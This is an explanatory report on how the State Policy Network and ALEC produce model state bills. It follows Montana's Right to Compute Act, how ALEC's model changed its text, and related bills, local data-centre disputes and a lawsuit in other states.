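# The State Policy Network, ALEC and Model Technology Bills in US States

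## The two organisations and how a model bill is made

The State Policy Network (SPN) and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) are US nonprofits that promote free markets and limited government in the states. SPN supports and connects think tanks, most of which work on the policy of a single state. ALEC brings state legislators together with companies and policy groups, and its members adopt model policies. These are template texts, with blanks for the state's name and laws, that any legislator may introduce as a bill, though some are only resolutions or statements of principle. Technology is a small part of this work. Four of the 74 models that ALEC approved at its annual meeting in July 2026 came from its technology committee.

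SPN and ALEC have real ties, but bill texts pass between think tanks, ALEC and legislators by more than one route. A think tank can give a draft directly to a legislator, and ALEC can turn a law that a state has already passed into a model bill, as it did with Montana's Right to Compute Act. Critics often describe the two organisations as one machine, in which SPN's think tanks supply the arguments and ALEC supplies the bills, which leaves out these other routes.

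### SPN and its think tanks

SPN began in 1986 as the Madison Group, an informal group of state think tanks named after the Washington hotel where they first met, according to State Policy Network's *Our Vision*. It became a charity in 1992 under Thomas Roe, a South Carolina businessman. Roe had told President Ronald Reagan that every state should have its own version of the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank in Washington. Reagan replied, according to InfluenceWatch, "do something about it".

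The State Policy Network (SPN) has 64 affiliates and more than 100 partners. The affiliates are independent state think tanks, such as Montana's Frontier Institute and Florida's James Madison Institute. The partners, which SPN used to call associates, are mostly national groups. Under the rules in SPN's *Join the Network*, an affiliate joins by invitation and must have charitable status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, have its own board and raise part of its money in its home state. It can then use SPN's coaching, training and help with strategy. According to SPN's *What We Offer*, some affiliates also get money from grant funds that support think tanks' issue campaigns and are financed by donors who want policy changes in the states.

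People have long argued over how much SPN directs the groups it helps. SPN says it "neither directs nor manages" its affiliates' work, and in 2013 its president, Tracie Sharp, told reporters that they were "fiercely independent". The same week, Jane Mayer of The New Yorker published remarks that Sharp had made privately to the heads of the affiliates. SourceWatch's *SPN Ties to ALEC* quotes them at length. Sharp compared SPN to the furniture chain IKEA: it would provide the "raw materials" and the "services", and each state group would do the assembly. She told the groups to take whatever was useful to them and adapt it to their own needs. She also said that donors often "have a very specific idea of what they want to happen". In the IKEA comparison, affiliates draw on the same materials, which is why similar proposals turn up in many states, but nobody makes them use those materials. The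 remark about donors is harder to reconcile with Sharp's claim that affiliates are fiercely independent.

Sharp led SPN for more than two decades. In August 2025 the State Policy Network (2025) named Christopher Dauer, then chief operating officer of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, as Sharp's successor. Sharp stayed on as an adviser.

SPN itself is fairly small. It reported revenue of $25.2 million for 2024, of which foundations gave 78% and companies 1% (State Policy Network, 2025). The Center for Media and Democracy's *Revenue for the State Policy Network and Its Affiliates Increased 77%* (2025) added up tax filings, mostly for 2023, and put the whole network's revenue at $270 million, although one gift of $23.3 million to Arizona's Goldwater Institute inflates that year's figure.

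### ALEC and its two kinds of member

A small group of conservative activists and state legislators founded ALEC in Chicago in 1973. Its members are legislators and the companies, trade associations and policy groups that ALEC calls the private sector. ALEC's July 2026 meeting in Orlando drew more than 1,800 people, over 400 of them state legislators.

Private members pay ALEC far more than legislators do. In 2019 Bill Meierling, then an ALEC vice president, told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, that private members paid at least $12,000 to join and that most paid between $12,000 and $25,000 a year. A seat on a task force, a committee that debates and votes on models in one field, cost them another $5,000. Legislators paid $100 for two years.

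ALEC's revenue reached a then-record $11.3 million in 2023, according to Sludge's *ALEC's Latest Tax Filing Shows Record Revenues* (2025). It fell to $10.9 million in 2024, according to filings collected in ProPublica's *American Legislative Exchange Council*. ALEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives $14.5 million for 2025. Legislators' dues supply less than 1% of the money, according to the Center for Media and Democracy. The center traced $19.1 million of ALEC's recent income to 105 foundations, companies and other sources, but could not trace most of the rest.

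Lisa Nelson is ALEC's chief executive. Its board consists entirely of state legislators, and Demi Busatta of the Florida House chairs it in 2026, as ALEC's *Board of Directors* records. Private members have a separate advisory council, which in 2025 included NetChoice and the Information Technology Industry Council, both technology trade associations, as well as Koch, UPS and the drug makers' association PhRMA.

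### What ties them together

A November 2024 copy of the State Policy Network's *SPN Directory* lists ALEC as a partner, and SPN has been a private member of ALEC for many years. The two may have been connected even earlier. An ALEC directory from 1987 names ALEC's executive director, Constance Heckman, as chair of the Madison Group. SPN's short account of its origins does not mention her role.

The fullest evidence on the think tanks dates from 2013 and comes from the Center for Media and Democracy, a left-leaning watchdog that campaigns against both SPN and ALEC. The Center runs a website called ALECexposed, and the subtitle of its report on SPN accuses the network of "Helping to Hijack State Politics and Government". The report, *EXPOSED* (Wilce, 2013), found that "at least 34" of SPN's members had direct ties to ALEC. Weeks later the Center raised the number to at least 35 of 64 affiliates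 and published a table with the evidence for each.

The table shows what counted as a tie. Twenty of the 35 think tanks had a seat on at least one ALEC task force. This is a substantial link, because task force members vote on model bills, and staff at many of these think tanks had sponsored or presented particular ones. The other fifteen had looser ties. Several had only hosted an ALEC speaker or shared a scholar with ALEC. New Mexico's Rio Grande Foundation is included because its founder won an ALEC award in 1981, and Missouri's Show-Me Institute because a former analyst had also worked at ALEC. "At least 35" is therefore a fair count of think tanks with some connection to ALEC, but about 20 is a better count of those that took part in making model bills.

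The table lists only two of those seats on the Communications and Technology Task Force. One was held by a former staff member of the Washington Policy Center, and the other by a board member of Minnesota's Center of the American Experiment who represented the cable company Comcast. SPN had its own representative, Randolph May of Maryland's Free State Foundation. In 2013, at least, the overlap was much greater in education, health and tax.

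Money links the two as well. Three of the largest known donors to ALEC also support SPN:

| Donor | To ALEC | To SPN itself, 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley Foundation | $3.6 million (2019–2024) | $1.6 million |
| Searle Freedom Trust | $1.5 million (2019–2023) | $4.2 million |
| DonorsTrust | just under $1.5 million (five years) | $26.6 million, with its sister fund Donors Capital Fund |

All of these sums come from the Center for Media and Democracy's reading of tax filings. InfluenceWatch, whose publisher is an SPN partner, repeats the SPN figures without disputing them. DonorsTrust passes on gifts from people who can stay anonymous, and its chief executive, Lawson Bader, chairs SPN's board. Wilce's report also claims that global corporations largely fund SPN. That is hard to reconcile with the 1% that SPN attributes to companies in its 2024 accounts, though a company could give through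 a fund like DonorsTrust without being named.

Grants made specifically for ALEC participation are stronger evidence of a link between the two organisations than common donors, which show only that the same people support both. In 2011 Donors Capital Fund gave ten SPN think tanks a total of $200,000 to take part in an ALEC meeting. Between 2008 and 2011 the two funds earmarked $688,800 for SPN and twelve of its members to cover ALEC fees and travel.

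Nobody has published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so the present size of the overlap is unknown. The available evidence consists of a few individual examples. Bob McClure, who heads the James Madison Institute, spoke at ALEC's July 2026 meeting on why free markets and limited government had "set Florida on the right track", in the words of ALEC's *Record Breaking Attendance in Orlando*. The institute was also a new member of ALEC's education task force in 2012. McClure's speech is evidence of friendly relations, but not of who wrote which bill. Hertel-Fernandez (2016), in *Whose Bills?*, a Harvard dissertation on corporate influence in the states, also treats SPN as one of ALEC's allies, but does not establish the size of the overlap.

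### From proposal to published model

ALEC's models on technology come from its Communications and Technology Task Force, which has nearly 200 members and five subcommittees, including ones for broadband and innovation, according to ALEC's *Communications and Technology*. Like every task force, it has two chairs, usually a legislator and someone from industry. A late 2024 text on city-run internet service shows how a proposal moves through the task force.

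The text came from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance (TPA), a national advocacy group that opposes government-owned broadband networks. The text would have a state or city exhaust every other option before building one. Meierling said in 2019 that only legislators can introduce ideas for models, and a legislator, Senator Eric Koch of Indiana, did back the TPA text. But Savickas (2024), in *TPA Introduces Model Policy on Government Owned Networks*, says the alliance introduced the model and Koch "also" introduced it. In practice, the rule requires a legislator's name on the proposal but lets anyone draft it. The Center for Media and Democracy credits many think-tank staff as sponsors in its 2013 table.

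A subcommittee votes first. In November 2024, one unanimously passed the TPA text. TPA announced the result, but not who voted or how many of the voters were legislators.

The full task force votes next, normally at ALEC's annual meeting in July or its States and Nation Policy Summit in December. The TPA text was due for a vote at the Washington summit in the first week of December 2024. The Center for Public Integrity found that a company's or think tank's vote counts the same as a legislator's at this stage. Critics object to this more than to anything else about ALEC. A text may also have to go through more than one task force. All four technology models that ALEC adopted in July 2026 went to a second one, such as health or energy.

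The board then makes the final decision, and no company has a vote there. "There's no rubber stamp here," Meierling said in 2019, adding that many texts fail. Members reviewed over 150 ideas in 2025 and approved 44 models at that year's annual meeting, but ALEC's report gives no figure for approvals at the December summit, so the share approved is unknown.

ALEC then puts the text on its website and marks it "Final". The library holds more than 1,000 models, and ALEC says it reviews each one at least every five years.

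Outsiders can follow very little of this process while it is happening. In 2017 ALEC kept an Arizona Republic reporter out of the task force sessions in Denver and discouraged members from photographing drafts. For the July 2026 meeting it offered a public livestream of the speeches in the general sessions, but the votes took place in task force meetings. Anyone can read the finished model, but ALEC's announcement of the four technology models from that meeting gives only a title and a summary for each, without the proposer or the vote count. The TPA draft was easier to follow than most because TPA, its sponsor, posted the full text before the task force voted. ALEC's next summit opens in Washington on 9 December 2026.

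Some models originate outside ALEC. Florida passed its "Stand Your Ground" self-defence law in 2005, and ALEC turned the statute into a model some months later. (After the killing of Trayvon Martin in 2012 drew attention to it, many companies left ALEC, which shut the task force responsible.) Copied bills can also come from other organisations. In 2012 a Minnesota legislator who was an ALEC member said he had received the text of an amendment on union fees from the Mackinac Center, SPN's affiliate in Michigan, although ALEC had its own model on the subject.

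### Lobbying or education

SPN, ALEC and the affiliates are all 501(c)(3) charities. Charities of this type may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of their activities, and they must report how much they spend on it. Critics say these groups lobby a great deal and report almost none of it.

Their best case is the Mackinac Center. In December 2012, Michigan passed a "right to work" law, which let workers in unionised jobs decline to pay for union representation. Mackinac had argued for such a law since 1990, its staff had discussed labour legislation with a state representative by email, and SPN gave its president an award for the law's passage. Yet the center reported no lobbying to the Internal Revenue Service for 2010, 2011 or 2012. Sandy Levin, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, asked the agency to investigate. Levin was a political opponent, and much of Mackinac's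 work consisted of articles and research that the law treats as education, but it is still surprising that the center reported no lobbying in the three years leading up to the law's passage.

SPN answers that its think tanks' "primary role is policy education and not lobbying", that the law allows charities some lobbying, and that SPN itself does not lobby "regularly or extensively". ALEC's praise of SPN members is slightly at odds with this. When ALEC gave Sharp an award in 2009, an ALEC scholar said that SPN members had "assisted legislators in drafting model legislation".

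The charge against ALEC is slightly different. Lisa Graves, a longtime critic who contributed to the 2013 report, argues that companies buy something better than lobbying, because a modest fee gets them an equal vote on the text before any legislature sees it. ALEC describes itself as a forum where legislators learn from business and from one another, and points out that legislators introduce the ideas and make the final decision. Debbie Lesko, who carried ALEC bills in Arizona before entering Congress, said that a template saves "reinventing the wheel" and that lawmakers can change it as they like. These replies address who proposes and who finally decides, but they don't really address Graves's point about who writes the text and votes on it in between. However, a model bill has no legal force, and a legislature can ignore one it dislikes.

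ALEC Action, ALEC's sister organisation, handles open campaigning for bills. It is registered under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so it may lobby without the limit that applies to a charity. It briefs legislators in state capitols, sends out alerts, builds coalitions and tracks bills. According to ALEC's annual report, the reforms it supported in 2025 were hospital price transparency, tax reform and "education freedom", ALEC's term for school choice, with none listed on technology.

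## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the ALEC model based on it

Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed on 16 April 2025, limits when state and local government may restrict people's use of computers, software and almost anything else that handles data. About four months later, ALEC turned it into a model bill of the same name, which repeats most of the Montana text word for word.

### From the Frontier Institute to ALEC

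The bill "emerged from the Frontier Institute", Montana's SPN affiliate, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Daniel Zolnikov, sits on the institute's board, so it is hard to separate the think tank's role from his own. Zolnikov had also sponsored a 2023 law that gave cryptocurrency miners a "right to mine". He told Pluribus that he wanted the new bill to show that Montana "went the opposite way of most states" on AI.

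It is less clear who first drafted the wording. Pluribus names no individual author or company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for a "right to compute" for decades, but he says in the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he had no part in writing the original bill. New Hampshire legislators also had a constitutional amendment on the subject before them when Montana acted.

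Zolnikov introduced the bill, SB 212, on 24 January 2025. The Senate passed it 50–0 on 1 March, and the House passed it 61–38 on 28 March (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). All eight Democrats on the House committee had supported it a week earlier, but on the final vote only three House Democrats supported it and 38 opposed it. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) describes "strong bipartisan votes", which fits the Senate much better than the House. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, wrote the article for the James Madison Institute, Florida's SPN affiliate.

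Barkley's notes give 11 August 2025 as the date ALEC adopted the model, which is consistent with a board decision after the July meeting. The wording also shows that Montana's text came first, because the ALEC model has the later version of several phrases that Montana's legislature changed between January and April. The model also keeps Montana's references to "sections 1 through 7", although it has nine sections.

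The Frontier Institute has continued to promote the law. When the law passed, the institute's policy director, Tanner Avery, said Montana had "planted a flag in the ground", according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law*. In March 2026 the institute's founder, Kendall Cotton, appeared on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* to discuss why other states might follow Montana (Frazier and Cotton, 2026).

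### The legal test

The main provision of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or use computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines some of the phrases in this provision very broadly.

"Computational resources" are tools, technologies, systems or infrastructure that help to process, store, transmit or use information. The definition lists hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning. It includes analogue tools as well as digital ones, so read literally it covers a filing cabinet. "Government actions" include state and local laws, ordinances, rules, permits, conditions, tests and administrative practices that restrict the "common or intended use" of the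 resource by its owner or the owner's guests.

A restriction needs a "compelling" interest behind it, which the Act defines as one "of the highest order in protecting the public". The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility run by AI develops a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes and other synthetic content;
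- preventing or stopping common law nuisances, such as unreasonable noise, that data centre buildings and equipment create.

A government can put forward interests that are not on the list. Even if an interest is listed, the restriction must still be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored. "Narrowly tailored" means that the restriction should reach little beyond the harm it addresses. The definition of a compelling interest also requires that less restrictive means be unable to achieve it. "Demonstrably necessary" implies that the government needs evidence for the restriction, and a plausible worry may not be enough.

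American courts call a test of this kind strict scrutiny. They apply it when government burdens a fundamental right such as free speech, and the government must justify the burden. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes it as the highest standard of review and very difficult to satisfy. Zoning and business rules normally face a much easier test, which requires only a reasonable link to a legitimate aim. The Montana Act extends the stricter test to many of these rules. Unlike strict scrutiny, which courts derive from the constitution, Montana's test comes from an ordinary statute.

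The Act could be considerably narrower because of a clause in its main sentence, which follows the description of restrictions on computing with "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The grammar leaves unclear whether this clause describes every such restriction or sets a condition. If it is a condition, a challenger must first prove an infringement of property or speech rights, and the Act would add much less to what the constitution already protects. The Act's statement of intent favours the first, broader reading, because it applies the test to "any restrictions" on private computing.

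### How the text changed

The R Street article calls ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* "essentially identical" to Montana's law. That is true of the right itself, but ALEC left out the one duty that Montana places on users of AI. The version of the bill that Zolnikov introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), contained a stronger form of that duty, which Montana weakened before passing the bill.

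| Provision | SB 212 as introduced | Montana's law | ALEC's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Compelling interests in public health or safety | Compelling interests in protecting the public | Same as Montana's law |
| Fees named as a government action | Yes | No | No |
| Duty where AI controls critical infrastructure | Ability to return control to humans; a backup plan, reviewed and tested every year | A risk management policy | None |
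| First example of a compelling interest | Ensuring that humans can shut the AI down | Ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy | Same as Montana's law |
| Definitions of "artificial intelligence system" and "critical infrastructure facility" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constitutional rights cited in the findings | Montana's rights to property and free expression | Same | A blank for each state to fill |

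The title of the introduced bill referred to "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The bill would have required operators to have a way to disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Zolnikov himself requested the Senate committee amendment that replaced this requirement with a risk management policy. The amendment is recorded in a marked-up copy of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). Some accounts missed the change. The news site westernmt.news listed a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual reviews among the law's requirements, though the law contains neither.

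The remaining duty is light. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, and the policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. (The Act also cites an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard, apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.) A plan the operator has already prepared under federal rules is enough. The duty applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Long exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks, cybersecurity tools and chatbots with an acceptable use policy. The Act sets no penalty for ignoring the duty.

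ALEC's model omits even Montana's requirement for risk management policies. It mentions risk management only as an example of a compelling interest, so a state that adopts the model unchanged could defend a separate law requiring such policies, but the model itself does not require them. This makes the model slightly more favourable than Montana's law to companies that run AI in power plants or water systems. The model also uses the terms "artificial intelligence system" and "critical infrastructure facility" without Montana's definitions.

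Two other changes between January and April gave government more room to regulate. The introduced bill accepted only government interests in public health or safety as grounds for restrictions, which might have excluded interests such as protecting consumers from financial loss. The final law accepts interests in "protecting the public" generally. It also no longer names fees among the government actions it covers, though a fee imposed by city ordinance might still fall under another word in the definition. ALEC's model includes both changes, but Zolnikov's committee amendment includes neither.

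### A county ban on data centres

Suppose a Montana county permanently bans new data centres. The Act names counties and ordinances, and a data centre is plainly infrastructure for processing information. The county could argue that "government actions" covers only restrictions on use by an "owner or invitees", and that a company with only a building plan doesn't own a data centre yet. This argument is not hopeless, but the main sentence also protects the ability to own computational resources, which a ban on building them restricts.

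The county would then need a compelling interest. Limits on noise and vibration are the easiest to defend, because both can amount to nuisances and the Act allows a government to prevent a nuisance as well as stop one. Pressure on water and electricity supplies is harder to treat as a nuisance. The Act's list of compelling interests is not exhaustive, so the county could argue that protecting these supplies is a separate interest of the highest order, but it would have to persuade a court.

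Even if a county has a good reason for a total ban, the ban would probably fail because it isn't narrowly tailored. The county could instead limit noise or set conditions on cooling systems to address concerns about water. Such limits have a good chance of surviving if the county has evidence for them. To defend a ban on every data centre, including small and quiet ones, it would have to prove that nothing milder would work.

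Missoula County has taken a middle course. In July 2026 its commissioners halted data centre construction and expansion for a year while planners revised the rules (Drew, 2026, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*). Krambu had proposed an AI data centre of up to 29 megawatts at an old mill site, but the plan fell through that same week. The county's resolution cited noise, vibration, heat, air quality, water and energy use. Karen Hughes, the county's planning director, said energy and water were the main issues. Those two grounds fit the Act's nuisance example least well. However, a temporary pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban. In November the commissioners accepted an impact study and told staff to draft new zoning rules (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). Rules based on that study would give the county some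 evidence of necessity to show a court.

Montana's 2023 right-to-mine law leaves less room for argument than the Right to Compute Act. Missoula County had earlier required cryptocurrency miners to obtain clean power, according to Route Fifty's *Legislators propose bills to back data centers, legislate blockchain technology* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets, MCA* (2025) bars local governments from keeping mining businesses out of industrial zones or imposing requirements on them that data centres do not also face. A county attorney can apply those rules fairly easily. The Right to Compute Act contains only a general test, and a county may not learn whether its ordinance meets that test until somebody sues.

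### A state law on very large AI models

The Act covers state laws, so it could apply if Montana's legislature required every developer that trains an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power to write and follow a safety plan. Whether such a law "restricts" computing would depend on its details. A duty to publish a plan would leave the developer free to train the model, but a ban on training without an approved plan would clearly be a condition on the use of computers.

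The state would have a strong claim to a compelling interest if the plans addressed risks to life or to essential services. The Act's preamble supports that claim because it refers to industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". The state would find it harder to show that the plans are necessary, because it would need evidence about the disasters they are meant to prevent, which may never have happened.

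The developer could argue that the requirement is poorly tailored because computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a large model may be harmless and a smaller one dangerous. Barkley similarly calls the computing thresholds in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "arbitrary", and he presents the right to compute as a "firewall" against such rules. The state could reply that a safety plan is one of the mildest requirements it could impose. A plan requirement would probably have a better chance of being upheld than a licence requirement or a cap on the size of models.

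However, the legislature could avoid the argument by adding a line that exempts the safety law from the Act, since an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature. Even without an exemption, courts generally follow the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes.

### Whom the Act can bind

The most serious objection to calling the Act a right is that the legislature can repeal it, whereas freedom of speech protects people against the legislature itself. The Act declares that Montana's constitutional rights to property and free expression "embody" a right to use computational resources. If the courts agreed, the right would bind future legislatures. But courts decide what the constitution means, and they are not bound by a legislature's opinion. New Hampshire's proposed amendment would have avoided this weakness by putting the right into the constitution.

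*The Right to Compute*, an essay in the newsletter Appleseed AI, is more optimistic and argues that Montana's legislature must now justify restrictions on AI with evidence. This is partly true politically, because opponents of a new AI bill can cite the Act and ask for evidence, but the legislature has no legal obligation to provide it.

The phrase "lawful purposes" raises a related problem because the legislature decides what is lawful. It could apparently remove any use of computers from the Act's protection by banning it, and the right would then protect only what the law already allows. The wording partly answers this by referring to lawful purposes rather than lawful uses. A company that runs a data centre to forecast the weather has a lawful purpose even if a zoning rule forbids the building. On this reading, a government cannot defeat the right just by banning the tool, though the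 state can still outlaw a purpose such as fraud. This fits the aim Barkley describes, to "punish harmful conduct, not generalized capability".

The better reply to both objections is that most government restrictions do not come from the legislature. Cities, counties and state agencies must obey state statutes and cannot exempt themselves. Montana placed the Act in a chapter of its code titled "State agency actions affecting private property" (Montana Legislature, *2-10-204. Right to compute, MCA*, 2025), and ALEC's model recommends a similar place in other states' codes. The Act has real force against these bodies. It also shifts power from local governments to the state, which fits poorly with the image of a citizen's shield against government.

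The Act has already left some local officials unsure of their powers. In Yellowstone County, Quantica Infrastructure has proposed a data centre on 5,000 acres near Broadview, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the county commission's chair, Mark Morse, said in Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*. The county's lawyers questioned the petition on other grounds in July, Drew reports, citing the state constitution and a Montana Supreme Court decision against a similar initiative on wind farms. Despite the Act, the Butte-Silver Bow commission voted in September to have a temporary moratorium drafted, according to Thompson (2026), in *Butte-Silver Bow County commission votes to pursue temporary moratorium on data centers*.

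### The first lawsuit

CubCloud AI, a company founded in Missoula, sued the city on 4 November 2026 in what appears to be the first court case under the Act. The previous month, the city council had adopted an ordinance to stop data centres from expanding within city limits. Weiss (2026), in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*, reports that the ordinance broadened the definition of a data centre to close what city staff called a "loophole". CubCloud says that the ordinance prevents it from expanding, that the city has no compelling interest, and that the rule is not narrowly tailored.

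*Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) reports that the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank in SPN's network, represents the company through the Big Sky Legal Project. The project's web page is on the Frontier Institute's site. Goldwater is now asking a court to enforce a law that another SPN think tank helped create.

Dave Roland, a Goldwater lawyer, argues that the city simply regards data centres as "the wrong type of business", and that a blanket restriction broad enough to catch CubCloud cannot be a narrow response to noise, light or pollution. Blanket restrictions are the kind of rule the Act makes hardest to defend. The city's most obvious defence is to rely on the nuisance example, but it would have to explain why limits on noise or light would not be enough. The court may also have to decide what remedy CubCloud can get if it wins,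 because the Act has no section on who may sue or what a judge may order.

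## Right to compute bills in other states

Montana still appears to be the only state with a right to compute law, though legislators in at least five other states have proposed one. The bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina share a good deal of wording with Montana's law and ALEC's model. Shared wording is common in state bills, and journalists and political scientists have written software to measure it.

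### What counts of copied bills can show

In the best-known count, published in 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million bills, most introduced between 2010 and October 2018, with more than 2,100 model bills. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, reporters gathered the models from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. Software then compared each model with the bills that shared a keyword with it, such as "guns", and looked for strings of at least six words that appeared in both. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and at least ten words.

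The two newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They found at least 10,000, and more than 2,100 of them became law, The Rural Blog (2019) reported. ALEC's models accounted for nearly 2,900 of the bills and more than 600 of the laws, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Models from the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan research group, accounted for over 4,300 bills and 950 laws.

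These totals depend on which models the reporters could find. The search used 1,120 ALEC models, about half of the collection. A group that hands its drafts to legislators privately would barely show up in the totals.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They used software to look for shared ideas as well as shared language. They estimate that 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws derived from the proposals, or about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all those enacted. Since the two percentages are close, ALEC's bills seem to have passed about as often as other bills.

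The borrowing was heaviest in legislatures with part-time members, few staff and short sessions. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found a similar pattern using leaked ALEC documents and a survey of legislators, both from 1995. Conservative and junior legislators were especially likely to sponsor ALEC bills. Defenders of copying argue in Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022) that it saves time for legislators who have little of it. Critics reply that borrowed text can clash with existing state laws and that the practice favours wealthy groups from elsewhere.

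A match between two texts doesn't show which came first. ALEC copied Montana's law, but Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes the law as "nearly identical to model legislation drafted by" ALEC, which could easily lead readers to conclude that Montana copied ALEC. A match also doesn't explain why a bill passed, because its supporters may have wanted the policy anyway. Text-matching software can also miss borrowed ideas that legislators have reworded. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled bringing ideas home from ALEC meetings as a legislator to "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine'".

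Legislators also copy one another. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared more than 2,400 state bills challenging national policies with over 1,000 model bills. Legislators were more likely to write their own text or take it from another state than to use a model. Montana's right to compute law and ALEC's model are so similar that the few differences between them are the best guide to which one a legislator used.

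### New Hampshire

Keith Ammon, a Republican in the New Hampshire House, proposed a right to compute before ALEC had a model on the subject. His proposed constitutional amendment, CACR 6, provided that the right to use "computation resources shall not be infringed". Ammon likened it to "the freedom of the press or the Second Amendment" (Boeh, *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, 2025). The House rejected the amendment by voice vote on 7 January 2026 (LegiList, *CACR 6*, 2026).

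The House formally received HB 1124, an ordinary bill sponsored by Ammon and four colleagues, on the same day. Its text, in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), is closer to ALEC's model than to Montana's law. All three list nearly the same four compelling interests, but HB 1124, like ALEC's model, omits Montana's duty to write a risk management policy and leaves "artificial intelligence system" and "critical infrastructure facility" undefined. HB 1124 also defines "government action", a term from the main provision of the two earlier texts, but never uses it, evidently because the drafters rewrote that provision and forgot to remove the definition.

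HB 1124 made the right stronger by removing the doubt in earlier texts about whether a challenger must first prove an infringement of property or speech rights. It provides that government may not restrict lawful computing "or otherwise infringe upon" those rights unless it meets the test. The bill also added privacy, which New Hampshire's constitution protects, to the rights it cites.

ALEC supported the bill from the first hearing, on 29 January. In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Jake Morabito (2026), ALEC's senior director of policy, told the House committee that the bill built on "many of the key principles" of ALEC's model. He added that government would have to justify new regulatory burdens "before they can take effect". The bill contains no procedure for that, so a rule would probably take effect and stay in force until somebody challenged it in court. Ammon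 had an AI tool give audio testimony to the committee.

The committee approved the bill 15–0 on 3 March, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March, according to the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026). Morabito had praised the bill without directly asking for votes, but ALEC Action, which has more freedom to lobby, urged "strong support" in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 21 April, the day of its hearing. The letter, *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), also describes the House's approval as unanimous, though a voice vote leaves no tally.

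The Senate committee disagreed with its House counterpart and voted 5–0 to refer the bill to interim study. The Senate agreed by voice vote on 14 May. Interim study lets a committee keep examining a bill after the session, but in the second year of New Hampshire's two-year term it ends the bill's chance of passing. Citizens Count, a nonpartisan guide to the legislature, lists the outcome as "did not become law" in *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

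The docket gives no reason for the Senate's decision. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 public submissions against the bill, 11 in favour and one neutral. People who object to a bill are often more likely to write in, so the tally is a poor guide to opinion in the state. Still, the senators would have seen little sign of public demand for the bill.

### Ohio and South Carolina

Ohio's HB 392, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, cannot have come from ALEC's published model, because Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced it on 7 July 2025, about a month before ALEC adopted the model. The bill uses mostly its own wording, but it repeats Montana's mistaken reference to a "4200" standard for AI. A copied mistake is better evidence of borrowing than a copied legal phrase, which two drafters could take from the same court decisions. ALEC's model doesn't contain the mistake because ALEC dropped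 the section containing it.

Ohio's bill would bind local governments and state agencies but expressly excludes the General Assembly. This makes its limits clearer than those of Montana's Act, which covers state laws but cannot bind the legislature. But Ohio's bill would also stop agencies from enforcing "any law" that fails its test, so it might still affect some state statutes. Unlike Montana's test, Ohio's does not require a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary".

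Ohio's bill would require operators that use AI in critical infrastructure to make their risk management policies conform to a recognised framework, whereas Montana only requires operators to consider one.

The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2026) follows Montana's law much more closely. The duty it imposes matches the one in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) almost word for word, including the wrong standard number. The bill also has Montana's long list of exempt technologies, which ALEC left out. Legislators therefore seem to have worked from Montana's law, even though ALEC had adopted its model four months before they filed the bill.

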